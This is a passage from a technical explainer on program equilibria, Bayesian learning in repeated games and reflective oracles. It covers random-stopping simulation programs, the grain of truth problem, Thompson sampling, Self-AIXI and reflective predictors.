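which gives x = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.526, close to the 1/2 that a reflective oracle gives the liar. In the earlier version with a fixed depth limit, the move depended on whether the limit was even or odd. Random stopping averages over both cases. Even depths are slightly more likely because the chain can stop at depth 0.

| ε | Copying program cooperates with itself | Contrary program cooperates with itself | Average number of copies run |
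|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | 66.7% | 2 |
| 0.1 | always | 52.6% | 10 |
| 0.01 | always | 50.3% | 100 |

The average number of copies, including the one at the top, is 1/ε. In the AXRP episode, Filan calls the repeated simulation a little wasteful, since proof-searching programs need to find their proof only once. Oesterheld agrees but suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and pick the depth at random without running the simulations. For two copying programs, it could output "cooperate".

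Grounded programs can also play Matching Pennies. Suppose each player shows heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the other. After simulating, the matcher copies the result and the mismatcher reverses it. The matcher then shows heads about 55.2% of the time and the mismatcher about 50.3%, so each wins almost exactly half the games.

But simulation only samples the opponent's behaviour and does not compare its output probability with a threshold. The liar with threshold 0.9 outputs 1 with probability 0.9, whereas a program that reverses a single sample of its own behaviour outputs 1 with probability near 1/2. To imitate this liar, a program would need many samples, and each sample would start more simulations.

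### When the copying program is in equilibrium

With the payoffs used earlier, two copying programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. Suppose a copying program's opponent cooperates with probability c, both in simulation and in the real game. The opponent's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c. If ε is below 1/2, this is highest when c = 1, where it equals 2. At ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.2.

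The copying program also cooperates with a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld explains that the proof is easy, because the copying program either cooperates at once or copies what the other program does. So the proof-searching program cooperates, and the copying program does too.

Like FairBot, the copying program cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. Filan considers this a flaw. Oesterheld is less sure, because an opponent could pick at random between CooperateBot and a program that checks how others treat CooperateBot. Against such an opponent, a program that exploits CooperateBot could end up with a lower payoff.

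### More players and programs that do not halt

With three players, the programs may never halt if each one simulates both of the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calculates that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. In that case, the probability h that the whole process halts is the smaller solution of h = ε + (1 − ε)h², which is h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the programs halt with probability 1/9.

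The paper solves this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count limits the depth of its simulations. It then passes the simulated programs a shortened sequence, so their own simulations can't go as deep. All the programs halt with probability 1, but if at least two of them use an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite because the number of simulations grows faster with depth than the probability of reaching that depth falls. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so storing their results makes the average running time finite.

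With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than the others could force them down to. The programs cannot sustain some of these payoffs without shared randomness.

In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. One or two defectors can take 14 each and leave the others nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. If all three defect, the first and second pirates get 14 each and the third gets nothing. The other two can therefore punish the first pirate for defecting only if they both hire a lawyer. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. Without shared randomness, the other two each detect the defection in simulation independently, at most 3/4 of the time. If each hires a lawyer whenever they detect it,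 both hire one in only 9 games out of 16, and the first pirate averages 10.75. The paper shows that no other response by grounded programs would keep that average down to 10.

All these programs also depend on opponents that halt. If the opponent runs forever, a program that simulates it does too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* leaves payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and Duclaux and colleagues restrict players to a set of programs that all halt against one another. Reflective oracles don't need this restriction, because completion assigns probabilities even to a machine that never halts.

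## Players who must learn how the others play

The oracle agents that played Matching Pennies had each other's source code, but most players don't. A Bayesian player starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might use, updates them after every round, and plays whatever is best given those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent usually chooses rock might choose paper instead of following the equilibrium strategy. But if the opponent is Bayesian too, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the other's strategy, which creates an information loop that runs through an endless series of rounds.

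Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. Their theorem covers games that the same players repeat forever, where each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. The main condition is that each player's beliefs give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth.

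Even a tiny grain is enough, because the true hypothesis gains probability relative to those that predict worse. If a player gives the true strategy an initial probability w, its total log loss over the endless game is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of someone who knew the strategy from the start. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits.

### A class that works until Tit for Tat joins it

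This condition is hard to meet, because a player's best response to its beliefs about some class of strategies may lie outside that class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that avoids this. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The grim-trigger strategy g_t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, plus g_∞, which defects only after the opponent does.

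Suppose a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies. Once either of them has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. Until then, the player only decides when to defect first, so its best strategy is some g_t, whatever its beliefs. With the payoffs used earlier, a player that barely discounts the future does better to wait another round before defecting if the opponent has more than a 1/2 chance of cooperating in both this round and the next. If the player is sure that the opponent will start defecting in round 5, it should start in round 4. Two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

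*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that once Tit for Tat is added, this class no longer contains all of its players' best strategies. Suppose a patient player is almost certain that its opponent is g₅ (probability 0.8) or Tit for Tat (probability 0.2). Its best strategy is to cooperate for four rounds, defect in round 5, and cooperate again from round 6 if the opponent cooperated in round 5. Against g₅, defecting in round 5 earns 1 instead of 0. Against Tit for Tat, it earns a total of 3 over rounds 5 and 6 instead of 4. Since g₅ is more likely, defecting is better on average. But the class doesn't contain this strategy, because g_t never returns to cooperation and Tit for Tat never defects first.

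Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a larger class changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again lie outside the class. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs about its members.

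### Two reasons to expect failure

Two well-known results suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) showed that four conditions cannot all hold in a range of repeated games that includes Matching Pennies:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains simple variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the moves renamed.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
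- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) considered what happens if each payoff changes by a tiny random amount. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and after a random change the probability of an exact tie is 0. So the players don't randomize. Either they fail to predict each other, or one can predict the other's move and irrationally fails to exploit it.

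### Building the class with a shared oracle

*A Formal Solution* builds a large class from machines that all consult the same reflective oracle. The construction has four steps:

1. List every machine that can query the oracle. Each machine reads the history of the game and outputs a move.
2. Complete each machine's output probabilities. Some machines may never halt, but the oracle's completion turns every machine on the list into a proper strategy.
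3. Mix the strategies by giving each a positive weight. A player can use the mixture to predict an opponent whose strategy it doesn't know.
4. Find a best response to the mixture.

The construction solves the problem if the mixture and the best response are both on the original list. The mixture is on the list if a machine can compute the weights and they add up to 1. The machine uses the oracle to estimate each strategy's probabilities, takes their weighted average, and picks a move at random with the resulting probabilities.

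Prediction is harder with the weights from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A program can approach these weights from below but can't compute how close it is. To predict the next move, it must divide by the probability that the weighted mixture of hypotheses gives to the history so far, and a lower bound on that denominator doesn't give a lower bound on the result.

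Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a machine Q that has its own source code. Q asks the oracle what probability its own completed strategy, ζ, gives to the history so far, and uses the answer as the denominator. Q never runs itself, so there is no endless regress. Let h be the player's moves so far, and let π(h) be the probability that strategy π makes them, given what the others did. The probability that ζ makes move a next then satisfies

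ζ(a | h) ≥ Σ w_π π(h) π(a | h) / ζ(h)

where the sum covers every strategy π in the class and w_π is its weight. This is an inequality because completion can only add probability. Multiplying both sides by ζ(h) gives

ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w_π π(ha)

So ζ gives every sequence of moves at least w_π times the probability that π gives it, which is enough for a grain of truth. Since ζ is the completed strategy of Q, it is on the list.

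The player finds its best response by estimating the long-run payoff of each move. Later rounds count for less, so it can reach any precision by looking far enough ahead. It then compares the moves with an oracle query, as in the one-shot game, and the oracle breaks ties. This procedure is also a machine with access to the oracle, so the best response is on the list too. If the opponent's shortest description is 1,000 bits long, the player's total extra prediction error from having to learn how the opponent plays is at most 1,000 bits over the whole game, even if the opponent is another Bayesian player of the same kind.

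The same construction removes a limitation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which plans optimally using a Solomonoff mixture of possible environments. Standard AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in any of those environments, so it has no grain of truth when it interacts with another AIXI. An ordinary oracle only recreates the problem at a higher level. Kusum explains that, for any deterministic oracle, machines with that oracle cannot compute the probabilities given by the best predictor of the processes the oracle makes available. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of processes it predicts.

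### How the construction avoids the impossibility results

The new class violates Nachbar's condition about deterministic strategies. A contrary strategy can use the oracle in round t to predict what the t-th machine on the list would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list. If it is number 40, the oracle predicts its move in round 40 with certainty, so the contrary strategy never makes the same move in that round. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class makes only moves that the contrary strategy might make.

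This also explains how Bayesian players can end up randomizing, although they always have a deterministic best response. *A Formal Solution* notes that machines with a reflective oracle typically can't compute the deterministic best responses. They can compute best responses in which the oracle breaks ties, often at random.

Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. The first is that the class is countable, so the argument can't add arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs. The second is that the oracle decides how to complete machines that may not halt, which affects the exact probabilities in the mixture. They argue that this influence is enough to make the two moves in Matching Pennies exactly equal in value. On this reply, the players' indifference depends on how the oracle has already completed those machines.

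The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem applies to the new class of strategies, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that it neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class. They do both, correct the paper's claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, and extend the construction to players with different sets of moves. In repeated Matching Pennies with a known payoff table and very heavy discounting, their players eventually show heads about half the time.

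### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. *A Formal Solution* shows this with two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, or even that there is another player. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins 2/3 of the rounds and the mismatcher wins 1/3. Either player could win every round by switching, the matcher to always showing heads or the mismatcher to repeating tails, tails, heads.

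Neither switches, because each has a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from a particular strategy leads to a payoff of 0 forever. Suppose the mismatcher thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that showing tails would have this result. Even if it expected to win every round otherwise, showing tails would be worth less than 1/3 on average, so it keeps showing heads. As long as it does, it can't get evidence that distinguishes this hypothesis from an otherwise identical one without the penalty. Both players correctly predict what they will see, but they never reach an equilibrium.

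A mismatcher who knew the payoff table would not have this fear and would have no reason to settle for winning a third of the rounds, because tossing a coin wins half of them on average against any opponent.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players test such fears. The player draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were certainly true. It does this for long enough to cover most of the future payoff that matters at that point, then updates its beliefs and draws again.

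Suppose the mismatcher is 99% sure that showing tails leads to ruin. A Bayes-optimal mismatcher would never show tails. A mismatcher using Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis in which tails doesn't lead to ruin about once in 100 draws, and it shows tails when that hypothesis recommends it. No ruin follows, so it can discard the hypothesis that predicted certain ruin.

The paper proves that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the environments that oracle machines can generate, each player's probability of being within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds for any computable game, repeated or not, and limit-computable strategies can achieve it. The equilibrium is weaker than the one for players who know each other's strategies, because the players don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Wyeth and colleagues add that the player must be able to use the oracle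 to compute prior weights that sum to 1, so their result doesn't cover Solomonoff's weights, which sum to less than 1.

If the danger is real, a player using Thompson sampling may eventually ruin itself. The proof relies on asymptotic optimality, which compares a player's expected payoff with the best it can still get from its current position. A player who can only get 0 from now on therefore counts as optimal.

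### Agents that predict themselves

A player can also be uncertain about its own future moves. Elliot Catt and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning it. It estimates the payoff of each available move, assuming it will later act as its self-model predicts, and chooses the move with the highest estimate. They argue that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, but their argument assumes that the agent's strategy belongs to the class its self-model covers. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies this assumption.

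The argument also needs a second assumption, roughly that departing from the predicted behaviour doesn't leave the agent much further from the best achievable payoff. Meulemans and colleagues show that this assumption can fail with Solomonoff's weights. Using dogmatic beliefs again, they construct a case where Self-AIXI never learns to play a best response, even though it has a grain of truth. The same can happen to any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They prove convergence for agents that plan further ahead as the game goes on.

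The agents in this theory predict their actions and observations together, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent can cooperate with an identical copy, whereas the earlier oracle agents defect. Solomonoff's weights support this reasoning because they favor worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones.

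Meulemans and colleagues build these agents with either a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a predictor that mixes all machines of a certain kind, each of which can query an oracle about the predictor itself.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each query | any machine | the shared predictor |
| Probability of never halting | the oracle assigns it to an output | the predictor leaves it out |
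| Agents' priors | can differ | must be the same |
| Oracle queries | no limit | a limit for each output bit |
| Planning | can cover the endless future | covers a finite number of steps |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction, because machines that never halt don't add arbitrary probabilities to its predictions. But its agents can only approximate the best plan, and they must share a prior as well as an oracle.

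### Learning a rule that covers only part of a sequence

Kusum asks whether a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that leaves much of what it sees unconstrained. For example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, and the predictor then gave the next even bit a probability at least a fixed amount below 1 infinitely often.

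The reflective predictor always learns the rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule for even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for odd bits. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the class and has positive weight. The two do equally well on odd bits, and the hypothesis is always right about even bits. The predictor's total log loss on even bits is therefore at most K + C bits, where K is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its log loss is at least one bit, so this happens at most K + C times. The proof doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction because hypotheses that copy its forecasts may lie outside its class.

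The result also covers rules that only give a range, such as "after two 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7". The predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1, no matter how the source behaves within it. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ε is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

Another of Kusum's results applies to every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing each forecast. If the predictor makes enough forecasts in some range, its average error on them tends to zero. Suppose the adversary always produces the bit that the predictor considers less likely. If the predictor gave 1 a probability below 0.4 infinitely often, the adversary would produce a 1 after each of those forecasts, and their average error would stay above 0.6, contradicting the result. The same reasoning applies to forecasts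 above 0.6 and to any other distance from 1/2, so the forecasts must approach 1/2, the same probability that a reflective oracle gives the liar machine.

Kusum also constructs an equally powerful predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. The construction stores this information in forecasts for specially chosen histories and changes at most one forecast along any actual sequence.

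### Can the players share an oracle?

The convergence results assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle, which has already selected one fixed point for their beliefs about each other. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to justify as a description of people.

In the earlier coordination game, the players get nothing unless they choose the same number. With one reflective oracle, both players choose 1, and with another, both choose 0. If one player consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they choose different numbers and get nothing, even though each oracle is consistent on its own.

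In a repeated game, the players may be able to recover. "Always choose 0" is an ordinary program, and the class contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle the player uses. A player can therefore learn to predict an opponent that behaves like an ordinary program, even if the opponent consults a different oracle or none. If the opponent's behaviour depends on its own oracle in a way that no machine with the player's oracle can reproduce, the guarantee fails, and the player may have no grain of truth.

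Part of the appeal of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is that the players reach an equilibrium without agreeing on one beforehand. A shared oracle weakens this appeal because it gives the players the same answers to questions that have several consistent answers, such as how to break ties and how to complete machines that never halt. The second reply to Foster and Young depends on these shared answers. But the oracle doesn't tell the players whom they are facing. They can start with different priors over a very large class of strategies, and they still have to learn from each other's moves. The theorem therefore shows that Bayesian learning can lead to equilibrium in that class, but it doesn't explain how independent players would come to share the oracle's answers.

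Limit-computability partly explains how two players could come to share a reflective oracle. If they run the same search, with the same list of queries and the same order of trials, they will approach the same oracle. But they would have to agree on the search program first, and neither could tell when its current guesses were accurate.

Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider assuming a shared oracle easier to defend for an agent that predicts itself, since one agent can sensibly use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.
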